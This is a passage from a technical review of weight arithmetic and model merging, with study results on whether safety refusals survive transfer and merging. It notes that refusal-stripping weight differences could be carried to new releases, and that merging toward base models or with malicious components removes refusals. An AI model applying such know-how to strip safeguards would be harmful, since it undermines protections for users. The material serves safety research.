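
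The recipe is still in use, although Llama 2 is now outdated. *EstLLM* (2026) describes an Estonian version of Llama whose developers did their own instruction tuning and then added a scaled chat vector. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) uses the same arithmetic because most languages have few or no instruction datasets.

### Reusing post-training on a new release

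Developers often release a new base model with the same architecture as the last one. Anyone who fine-tuned the old model then has to repeat the work, unless the weight changes from that fine-tuning also work on the new base. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, using the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. They took the weight difference between each version's base and chat models and added it to the other version's base model. Their benchmarks included GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems.

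| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + difference from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + difference from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

Adding the weight difference from the other version made both base models follow instructions well. On MATH, the score depended more on the difference than on the base model. The new base with the old difference scored about the same as the old chat model, while the old base with the new difference came much closer to the new chat model. If alignment behaves the same way, a developer who reuses an old difference will get the old refusals, including any gaps in them.

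In *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same test at Meta, which makes Llama. Adding the Llama 3 difference to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 produced a model that reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's performance on average. When they varied the coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5, scores changed little and mostly peaked near 1.

They also moved a medical specialist to the new release. Its IFEval score rose from 52.3 to 75.4, while its score on clinical knowledge fell from 94.3 to 89.4. In a test closer to the chat vector, they first trained Llama 3.1 on a document it had never seen, then added the chat difference. The result answered 76.7% of questions about the document correctly, while the official chat model answered none. However, the 8-billion-weight version's score on one software tool-use test fell from 67.9 to 56.5.

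Cao and colleagues predict such results by taking the new base model's score and adding the gain that post-training gave the old one. Over hundreds of measurements, these predictions explained more than 99% of the variation, but they can be far off on a single test. For API-Bank, another test of tool use, the method predicts 60.6 for the 70-billion-weight model, which scored 82.9.

Both studies measured skills and instruction following, not refusals. The chat vector results are better evidence about alignment, though they are older and come from smaller tests. Someone who has stripped the refusals from one release could also try to remove them from the next by adding the resulting change in weights.

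### Why the models need a common ancestor

Even a small mismatch in architecture limits what can be transferred. Breeze has a larger vocabulary than Mistral, so Huang and colleagues had to leave out the embedding and output layers, which convert words to numbers and back.

Having the same architecture isn't enough to move alignment between models, because a weight has meaning only in relation to the other weights. For example, a tiny network that scores how strongly to refuse a request might have two inputs, whether the request is harmful and whether it is medical, and two neurons that each pass on one input.

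- In network A, neuron 1 passes on "harmful" and neuron 2 passes on "medical". The refusal score is 0.2 × neuron 1 + 0.1 × neuron 2.
- In network B, the neurons are the other way round. The refusal score is 0.1 × neuron 1 + 0.2 × neuron 2.

The two networks compute the same function. Suppose safety training raises network A's first output weight from 0.2 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The output weights then change by (0.7, 0).

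| Network | Refusal score, harmful request | Refusal score, medical request |
|---|---|---|
| A or B before the edit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A + difference | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B + difference | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B + difference with its entries swapped | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Network B now refuses medical questions but is no more likely than before to refuse harmful ones. The difference was correct for network A, but its first entry applies to a neuron that has a different function in network B.

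The same thing holds for whole layers. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two successive layers, σ is the function that each neuron applies to its input, and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons between the layers, then

W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x)

Reordering the neurons in one layer doesn't change a network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Ten neurons can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, and real layers have thousands of neurons. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same order.

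Copies of one model start with every neuron in the same role. Further training shifts the weights gradually and is unlikely to make two neurons swap roles, so a weight difference taken from one copy usually still works when added to the other. The success of the Llama swap suggests that Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are related in this way.

### Relatives can drift too far apart

A common ancestor doesn't guarantee success. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems. They then added each difference to the other checkpoints. The first stage of pre-training used general web text, and the second used better text and more science and mathematics. These are GSM8K scores:

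| Source of the difference | Added to the checkpoint at the end of stage 1 | Added to the checkpoint at the end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No difference added | 24.4 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| Stage 1, 929,000 steps (end) | 60.4 (its own) | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, 6,000 steps | 22.6 | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, 12,000 steps (end) | 24.0 | 75.5 (its own) |

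Adding the weight difference from a checkpoint halfway through stage 2 to the final model worked better than fine-tuning the final model directly, but adding one from early in stage 1 severely damaged it. The number of steps between two checkpoints did not reliably predict whether a difference would transfer. Within stage 1, differences transferred across hundreds of thousands of steps, but 6,000 steps of stage 2 were enough to stop later differences from working on earlier checkpoints.

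Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are close and linearly connected, meaning that error stays low along the straight line between their weights. They also think stronger models make better use of a transferred weight difference. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the later checkpoints were also the stronger ones.

Instruction following transferred to a mismatched checkpoint better than mathematics did. When Lin and colleagues added the finished OLMo 2 model's full chat difference to the checkpoint from the end of stage 1, IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the finished chat model's 75.6. GSM8K rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, far below the chat model's 85.3. A disposition may therefore be easier to move than a skill that depends on what the base model has learned. This experiment did not test whether refusals would move as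 easily.

*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports that transfer was more reliable when the borrowed weight difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the one the target model would have learned by itself. Checking this in advance requires training the target model, which is the work that transfer was supposed to save. The paper describes when transfer succeeds as an open question.

### Putting the neurons in order

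If the transfer fails because the two models order their neurons differently, one remedy is to reorder the difference before adding it. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) did this for two CLIP image models with the same architecture but different pre-training. Its method, TransFusion, needs no data. It first matches the attention heads of the two models, then the units inside each pair of heads.

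| Image task | Target model's accuracy | Change after adding the raw difference | Change after reordering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 49.0% | −7.6 points | +5.0 points |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0% | −22.0 points | +3.6 points |

Reordering the neurons turned a large loss into a small gain, which supports the explanation. But the original specialists scored above 95% on these tasks, so most of their skill didn't transfer. The two models' neurons probably don't match one to one in any order.

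Models of different widths also have weight matrices of different sizes, so a weight difference from one can't be added directly to the other. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports that padding the smaller difference with zeros caused a large drop in accuracy. Its method and the one in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) first line up the internal coordinates of the two models. The tests covered image classification and text classification with T5, and the transferred differences carried task skills, not alignment traits.

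### Describing a task by its effect

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, stop moving weights altogether. They describe what a fine-tune did to a model's outputs, then edit another model to produce the same effect. They work with CLIP and similar models, which compare images with labels by turning both into vectors. The method has four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled images for the task and a list of its class names.
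2. In the source model, measure the cosine similarity between every image and every class name before and after fine-tuning. The table of changes is the task's descriptor.
3. In the target model, use least squares to find a matrix A that reproduces those changes when it turns each image vector f into f + Af.
4. Multiply the target's last layer by I + αA, where I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength.

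If fine-tuning raises the similarity between a photograph of a forest and the word "forest" from 0.20 to 0.32, the descriptor's entry for that pair is 0.12. With 300 images and 10 class names, the descriptor has 3,000 entries, whatever the size of the model. Reordering the model's neurons doesn't change these entries, so the descriptor avoids the two-neuron problem.

Park and Cho fine-tuned six families of models on eight tasks. Descriptors of the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for different tasks in the same model. They argue that each model's weight change is a "shadow" of one underlying task vector that belongs to no particular model. The agreement is real but loose, since two satellite-image tasks in the same model had a similarity of 0.573, higher than the average for the same task across models.

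Adding two tasks to a target model with descriptors from two other models raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 79.1% on one task and 72.6% on the other. These gains were 80% and 74% of those from the target's own descriptors. ImageNet accuracy fell by about three points. Subtracting another model's descriptor lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the unwanted task and 6.7 points on ImageNet. Descriptors from other models gave no gain on two of the eight tasks, recognising car models and recognising scenes.

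When Park and Cho added a quarter of each raw weight difference to another model of the same architecture, accuracy stayed at 56.7%. Rinaldi and colleagues found that the same operation damaged the model, but they added the full difference.

These results can be explained without the shadow idea. The target learns to imitate how another model's outputs changed, which is close to distillation, the standard practice of training one model on another's outputs. Park and Cho describe a second version of their method, which trains a LoRA module on the descriptor, as a kind of distillation.

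The experiments also included models that match sound to text, but none of them concerned alignment. The method needs a model that compares two kinds of input, so it can't run on an ordinary language model. It also needs a list of class names to measure against, which a refusal doesn't have.

### Moving safety between language models

Work on transferring safety has mostly stayed within families of related models. Wu and colleagues present EnchTable as independent of architecture. It works on several architectures, but it trains a new safety vector for each one and doesn't transfer vectors between them. It also needs an aligned model with the same architecture as the specialist model. With EnchTable, unsafe answers fell from 32.4% to 5.4% in a Qwen programming model and from 64.8% to 15.0% in a Mistral model, and both models' programming scores rose by three to four points.

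*SafeGene* (2026) introduces a safety module that people can reuse on different fine-tunes by adjusting only one coefficient per layer, but only within a family of models with compatible architectures.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) comes closest to an exception. Its method finds an activation direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and writes it into the weights as a rank-one change. A direction from a model with 32 billion weights made a 14-billion-weight model safer, with little effect on its other abilities. Activation directions, like weights, depend on the order of a model's neurons, so this transfer may mean that the two models' internal coordinates are related in some way. But the method transferred an activation direction, so the result doesn't establish that the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's would also transfer.

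## What survives when an aligned model is merged with a specialist?

The specialist's skill usually survives a merge, but the aligned model's refusals may not. Two studies tested merged models on harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. In one, the merged models answered 99.7% of the prompts safely. In the other, the worst merge answered 48.3% safely, although the two studies did not use identical prompts or judges. Much of the gap probably comes from how much of the weight change from alignment training each merge kept, and from whether the researchers checked safety when choosing the settings.

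### Averaging, weighted addition and TIES

Suppose a developer has an aligned model and a specialist that both started from the same base model. Their task vectors are the alignment vector and the specialist vector. Averaging the two models adds each vector to the base at half strength, and averaging five models would add each at a fifth. In weighted addition, the developer chooses a coefficient for each vector. The coefficients don't have to sum to 1, so the developer can add both vectors at full strength.

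Both methods run into trouble when two fine-tunes push the same weight in opposite directions, because the changes partly cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a way to settle such conflicts:

1. Trim each task vector. Keep its largest entries, 20% of them by default, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total becomes the agreed sign.
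3. Average only the changes that have the agreed sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the base model.

Here is an example with three weights, in which trimming keeps the two largest entries of each vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment vector | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Specialist vector | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Plain average | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
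| TIES | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The two vectors change weight 1 in opposite directions. Averaging them leaves a change of +0.1, which may be too small to help either behaviour. TIES keeps the alignment vector's full +0.6 and discards the specialist's −0.4. If the specialist's skill depended on that weight, the merged model will be worse at it.

Yadav and colleagues found that sign conflicts occur even between two models and become more common as the number of models grows. On the text model T5-large, merged models scored 59.6 with plain averaging, 73.3 with weighted addition and 76.9 with TIES, compared with 88.8 for the separate specialists. With default settings on the smaller T5-base, however, TIES scored lower than weighted addition (69.7 compared with 73.2). None of these tests measured safety.

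### Merges chosen for their skill

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2, a science and mathematics specialist, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist. They used Llama Guard 2 to measure how often each model answered safely on 1,733 unsafe BeaverTails prompts.

| Model | Mistral pair, safe answers | Science accuracy | Llama pair, safe answers | Biomedical accuracy |
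|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 91.5% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| Specialist | 64.8% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES, automatic search on domain data | 61.6% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES, automatic search on domain and safety data | 78.1% | 54.2% | 96.0% | 73.6% |

For the grid search, the researchers tried many settings and reported the merge with the best domain accuracy. The automatic search, called EvoMM, starts from random settings, scores the resulting merged models, and tries new settings close to the best ones. When EvoMM scored only domain answers, the Mistral merge was less safe than the specialist used to make it.

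The researchers' remedy is to score refusals as well. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the models in the merge answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The search then looks for settings that minimise

total error = error on refusals + α × error on domain answers

Raising α from the chosen 0.3 to 1 lowered the Llama merge's share of safe answers from 96.0% to 88.9% and did not improve its biomedical accuracy, which was 73.4%. Even a search on refusals alone gave competitive accuracy.

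This safety data only helps to choose a few numbers, such as the coefficients and how much to trim. It doesn't train any weights, so it can't supply refusals that none of the models has. Hammoud and colleagues therefore assume that at least one model in the merge is well aligned.

Adding a third model, WizardMath, to the Mistral pair made the merges less safe. When the search used only domain data, the TIES merge gave 49.1% safe answers and the DARE-TIES merge gave 48.3%, both below the 65.0% of the least safe parent. DARE-TIES drops entries at random, as DARE does, before resolving sign conflicts. Adding safety data to the search raised the TIES figure to 76.6%, almost exactly what the grid search had reached without safety data. The safest three-model merge in the study scored 81.1%, about ten points below Mistral.

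Some of the damage came from the quality of the domain data, since the models had written their own domain questions for the search. Replacing these with real questions raised the share of safe answers from 79.8% to 89.7% in the domain-only search on the Llama pair. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is therefore a bit strong, at least for that pair.

Choosing by skill seems to have hurt refusals in a newer experiment too. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained five LoRA specialists from Qwen 3.5, for safety, mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual questions, and merged all five. These are the results for the version with 4 billion weights, when each specialist had trained until its error on held-out data was lowest:

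| Method | Refusals on HarmBench | Average accuracy on the other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 25.5% | 48.1% |
| Greedy soup | 23.0% | 56.3% |
| Weighted addition | 42.0% | 58.2% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 51.1% |

Greedy soup adds one specialist at a time and keeps it only if the merged model's score improves. The score measured accuracy, not refusals, so the method may have left out the safety specialist. Weighted addition preserved the most skill, and TIES preserved the most refusals. Training each specialist three times as long raised the refusal rate with TIES to 68.5%, while plain averaging reached at most 25.5% at any training length.

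Kozodoi and colleagues think TIES does well because it filters out noise from the other specialists. A simpler reason may be that TIES doesn't dilute changes made by only one specialist. If only the safety specialist changes a weight, by 0.5, averaging five models shrinks the change to 0.1, while TIES ignores the other four models' zeros and keeps the full 0.5. The study doesn't report a refusal rate for the safety specialist on its own, so we can't tell what share of its refusals survived.

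### Adding the whole alignment vector

The best results for safety come from a method that doesn't dilute the alignment vector. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, call it MergeAlign:

merged = base + domain vector + alignment vector

The merge adds both vectors with a coefficient of 1, although the paper calls it interpolation. Lower coefficients worked less well. The chat vector method uses the same sum, but with Chinese training instead of medical or financial training.

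The base model was Llama-3-8B, the alignment vector came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the specialists were two public models trained further on medicine and finance. The researchers tested safety on 659 red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers, and 3,021 BeaverTails prompts.

| Model | Medical score | Safe, red-team | Safe, BeaverTails | Financial score | Safe, red-team | Safe, BeaverTails |
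|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 67.8% | 74.5 | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 70.8 | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 99.7% | 74.1 | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3% | 95.5% | 73.2 | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Preference training with LoRA | 59.8 | 45.8% | 81.5% | 74.1 | 49.6% | 83.7% |

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The version here gave the specialist more influence in the middle layers and the aligned model more in the first and last ones. The last row shows ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It used only 7,000 examples here, so it is a weak stand-in for proper alignment training. When Thakkar and colleagues used ORPO to update all the medical model's weights, the share of safe answers on BeaverTails rose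 to 89.6%, but the medical score fell to 58.6.

The safety gain is large, but the evidence that the expertise survived is weaker. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already scored within four points of each specialist, so there was little expertise to lose. Scores on individual tests changed more than the averages did. The merged financial model gained 8.8 points on one sentiment test and lost 6.8 on a test of questions about financial reports.

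The method also failed in one case with Qwen2.5 models. It made a mathematics specialist less safe and worse at mathematics, although it made a programming specialist safer with little loss of performance. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Alternatively, the mathematics model's long extra training may have moved it too far from the base model, as happened with some OLMo 2 checkpoints.

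A little algebra helps to explain why this study and the 2024 one disagree. Hammoud and colleagues treat the aligned model as the starting point and add a multiple of the difference between the specialist and the aligned model. If both descend from the same base, and leaving aside what TIES trims, that gives

aligned + λ × (specialist − aligned) = base + (1 − λ) × alignment vector + λ × specialist vector

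Raising the specialist's share of the merge lowers alignment's share by the same amount. At λ = 0.6, the merge keeps only 40% of the alignment vector, whereas MergeAlign keeps all of it. Adding both vectors in full is also risky, because the merged model can end up further from the base than either parent. This may have happened with the mathematics model.

It also matters whether the specialists started from an aligned model. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) tested standard methods before applying its own correction. Safety scores were 0.40 to 0.45 for merged specialists from Llama-3.2-3B, across seven methods, and 0.74 to 0.80 for those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, across three. The choice of method mattered much less than the choice of model, but the second model is also larger, so alignment may not account for the whole difference.

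### Merging models or mixing their data

Developers who hold the training data can train one model on all of it instead of merging. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on preference data for different combinations of these traits. They then merged the five versions of each model using 13 methods, and compared the results with models trained on data mixed in three ways.

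The overall gain in the table is the average of the relative improvements in the three traits. SaladBench tests responses to harmful requests. OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. HaluEval-Wild tests for made-up answers and is used to measure honesty. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

| Method | Overall gain, Mistral | Overall gain, Llama | SaladBench, Llama | OR-Bench, Llama | HaluEval-Wild, Llama |
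|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 |
| Best data mixing | 1.5% | 10.2% | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| Plain averaging | 0.0% | 7.4% | 91.7 | 41.5 | 57.8 |
| Weighted addition | 0.6% | 2.8% | 91.4 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| TIES | 1.0% | 0.5% | 89.1 | 29.1 | 54.3 |
| RESM | 3.4% | 15.0% | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 |

Only some merging methods beat mixing data, although Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is superior. Of the 13 methods, four beat the best data mixture on Llama and four on Mistral, but only two beat it on both. Yang and colleagues designed one of those two, RESM. Both work on each vector's main directions, as do the best methods on the eight image tasks.

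The overall gain also hides changes in harmlessness, the average of SaladBench and OR-Bench scores. Nearly all of RESM's improvement on Llama came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and it was slightly less safe than the original on harmful ones. That may be a good tradeoff for a model that refuses too much, but it isn't evidence that merging strengthens refusals.

On Llama, plain averaging improved honesty more than the best data mixture did. But on Mistral, all 13 merges lowered it, from 62.2 to between 56.1 and 61.8, while the three data mixtures left it at about 62.

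An earlier paper with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), studied a simpler case with Aya 23, a multilingual model. It merged a general model with one trained only on safety data. Giving the safety model a weight of 0.3 reduced harm more than training on a mixture with 15% safety data. General performance fell as that weight rose. The result might differ for a mixture with more safety data.

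For skills, merging can be hard to distinguish from joint training. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used AppWorld, which tests whether an agent can carry out tasks in everyday apps. Reinforcement learning raised success from 6.6% to between 12% and 16%, with no significant differences among the merged models, the specialists and the jointly trained model. Because the success rates were low and overlapping, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

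### Moving an aligned model back towards its base

Sometimes the skill worth recovering belongs to the base model itself. Base models tend to be well calibrated, which means that their confidence matches how often they are right. If a model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping answers with similar confidence:

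calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 40% right, the error is 0.5. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that instruction-tuned models have errors of about this size. They merged such models with their own bases, so that λ = 0 is the base and λ = 1 the instruction-tuned model. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B, where MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test:

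| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

Moving the weights a tenth of the way back towards the base model improves calibration and accuracy, and IFEval drops by less than a point. But the ToxiGen score falls by 28 points, about two-thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. The halfway merge has the best accuracy in the table but keeps none of the safety gain.

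Qwen2.5-7B lost its ToxiGen gain even faster, falling from 82.8 to 58.1 at λ = 0.9. Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than the base, but all nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the base's 60.3. They also argue that merging adds no new risk to the world, because the base models are already public. This does little to reassure a company that wants to deploy the merged model as an assistant.

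The ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 for half the range, which looks more like a model giving the same answer to every question than a measured level of toxicity. The drop in the score is real, but it doesn't show how many toxic outputs the model would produce. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed across all the merges.

Farn and colleagues used much the same arithmetic to make models safer. They averaged a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it had started from, which restored refusals. Here the earlier model is unaligned, so moving the weights toward it removes refusals.

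### When one vector is much longer than the other

A merge can also keep the refusals but lose the skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT and merged them with equal weights. One version learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, using the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset.

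| Model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

(SLERP matches averaging because the two models' full sets of weights point in almost exactly the same direction, so the arc between them is nearly a straight line.)

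All the merged models kept the refusal behavior but lost the ability to grade. Guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so a model that scores 12.7% must often fail to give a usable grade. The TIES merges also inherited the refusal model's tendency to refuse about a quarter of harmless prompts.

The two task vectors hardly conflict in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector is four to five times longer than the grading vector. Across layers, the refusal vector's length ranges from 0.84 to 1.41 and the grading vector's from 0.20 to 0.35. Choudhary and colleagues link this difference partly to the amount of training data, which was about 262,000 examples for the refusal model and about 9,000 for the grading model.

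To see what the difference in length does, take two vectors at right angles with lengths 4.5 and 1:

length of the sum = √(4.5² + 1²) ≈ 4.61

cosine with the longer vector = 4.5 / 4.61 ≈ 0.98

cosine with the shorter vector = 1 / 4.61 ≈ 0.22

The sum points almost the same way as the refusal vector. Averaging halves the sum's length and leaves both cosines unchanged.

However, adding a nearly perpendicular vector doesn't remove any of the shorter one, so a cosine of 0.22 can't explain the lost skill by itself. One possible explanation is that the two changes compete on prompts such as harmful medical questions, which call for both a grade and a refusal, and the refusal vector has the stronger effect. Another is that averaging halves the grading vector, which might then be too weak to produce grades even without the refusal vector. Merging the grading model with the original Gemma would test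 the second explanation, but the study doesn't include that control.

TIES does remove part of the shorter vector. When two changes to a weight have opposite signs, TIES drops the smaller one, and the refusal vector had the larger change in 73.5% of these conflicts. In the original method, trimming shouldn't also favour the longer vector, because TIES trims each vector separately and keeps the same share of both, but Choudhary and colleagues say that it does.

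Rescaling the vectors to the same length before merging would give the sum a cosine of 0.71 with each, but it would also change how strongly the model shows the behaviours. Shrinking the refusal vector from 4.5 to 1 leaves 22% of the trained change, so the model may stop refusing. Stretching the grading vector to 4.5 instead moves the weights far beyond any point that training reached.

Choudhary and colleagues left this test to future work. In their closest experiment, they retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which reduced the share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%.

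| Merge with the smaller refusal model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal model alone | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Plain averaging | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% |

The researchers are generous in reading this as causal support for the idea that length decides which behaviour survives. Grading didn't recover with averaging, SLERP or TIES, and DARE-TIES recovered a little of it but lost almost all the added refusals. They don't report the new vector's length in each layer, so it may still have been the longer one. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of behaviours, and the merges used only equal weights.

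*ACLArena* (2026) describes a scheme that rescales task vectors for agent skills, giving larger coefficients to the abilities that come out weakest after merging. Because the coefficients depend on performance, the scheme doesn't assume that vectors of equal length have equal effects. For a mix of refusals and skills, this seems a better starting point than matching lengths.

### Merging in companies' own training

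Several companies now routinely merge models during post-training. Cohere's report on its enterprise model, *Command A* (2025), describes training separate experts for different domains and combining them by weighted averaging. The merged model lost 1.8% of the experts' performance on average, with the largest loss in code. Cohere then trained the merged model further on human preferences, so its final alignment doesn't depend on what survived the merge.

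The food-delivery company Meituan merged experts in mathematics, coding and agent tasks for its reasoning model. According to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), Meituan rescaled the task vectors to balance their sizes, dropped redundant entries much as DARE does, then erased changes that went against the majority direction. This is a practical use of rescaling, but the report credits the result to the whole procedure and doesn't list refusal among the merged skills.

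Companies also merge models because training on everything at once can fail. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's self-hosted model that had to follow instructions exactly, call software functions and remain good at general tasks. Joint reinforcement learning repeatedly made it worse at following instructions, because it improved on the other rewards while meeting strict constraints less reliably. Long training on a single domain damaged its general abilities. The developers therefore trained three experts and merged them with SLERP in two stages.

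*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares merging with joint training and with distilling several experts into one model. It recommends distillation for preserving each expert's gains, although distillation takes the most compute overall. When compute is limited, it recommends merging, which takes almost none once the experts exist.

These companies trained the experts themselves and could test or retrain the result before release. People who merge downloaded models often know little about how those models were trained, and a malicious contributor can supply a component designed to make the merged model harmful.

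## How should the coefficient be chosen and the result tested?

Researchers usually choose a coefficient by trying a range of values, measuring the trait and the side effects at each one, and confirming the choice on new prompts. The choice of test also matters. In SkillSafe-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of merged models, some models that looked safe on a fixed list of harmful requests failed up to three times as often when the test adapted to the model.

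### Sweeping the coefficient

Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 coefficients between 0 and 1 on image models and 11 on GPT-2. Someone repairing a model's refusals could proceed like this:

1. Keep three separate sets of prompts, for making the vector, choosing the coefficient and running the final test.
2. Set limits on the side effects before seeing any results.
3. At each coefficient, measure attack success, refusals of harmless requests, and the skills that the model should keep.
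4. Among the coefficients that respect the limits, take the one with the lowest attack success rate, and run the final test once.

The table shows invented results for a medical model that lost many of its refusals in fine-tuning.

| Coefficient | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Medical accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% | 60% | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 2% | 60% | 8.0 |
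| 0.5 | 8% | 4% | 59% | 8.1 |
| 0.75 | 5% | 15% | 58% | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | 3% | 40% | 53% | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 10% | 22% | 75 |

Up to a coefficient of 0.5, the vector mostly repairs refusals. Between 0.5 and 1.0, attack success falls only a little further, while the model starts refusing ordinary medical questions. At 1.5, the text is garbled, so the model neither helps with harmful requests nor writes many recognisable refusals. Choosing by attack success alone would therefore select 1.5, the worst model in the table. If the model may refuse at most 5% of harmless requests and lose at most one point of medical accuracy, the choice is 0.5.

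The final test needs new prompts because the best coefficient's measured score is partly due to chance. Suppose five coefficients all have a true attack success rate of 10%. With 100 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the five measured rates will be about 6.5% on average, but the expected rate for that coefficient on new prompts is still 10%.

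Real sweeps of the coefficient show similar trade-offs. *Look the Other Way* (2025) applies negation to models that design molecules. As the coefficient grew, the share of chemically valid molecules fell steadily, while the share of successful designs rose to a peak and then dropped. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* tests negation on image models. Accuracy on the unwanted task at first fell much faster than accuracy on the control tasks. Beyond a coefficient of 1 they fell together, and the last eight-point drop on the unwanted task came with a 25-point drop on a control task.

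Activation steering has the same problem. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two Qwen models first refused more unsafe requests as steering got stronger, then refused almost none. They also refused more safe requests, reaching about 52% on one test.

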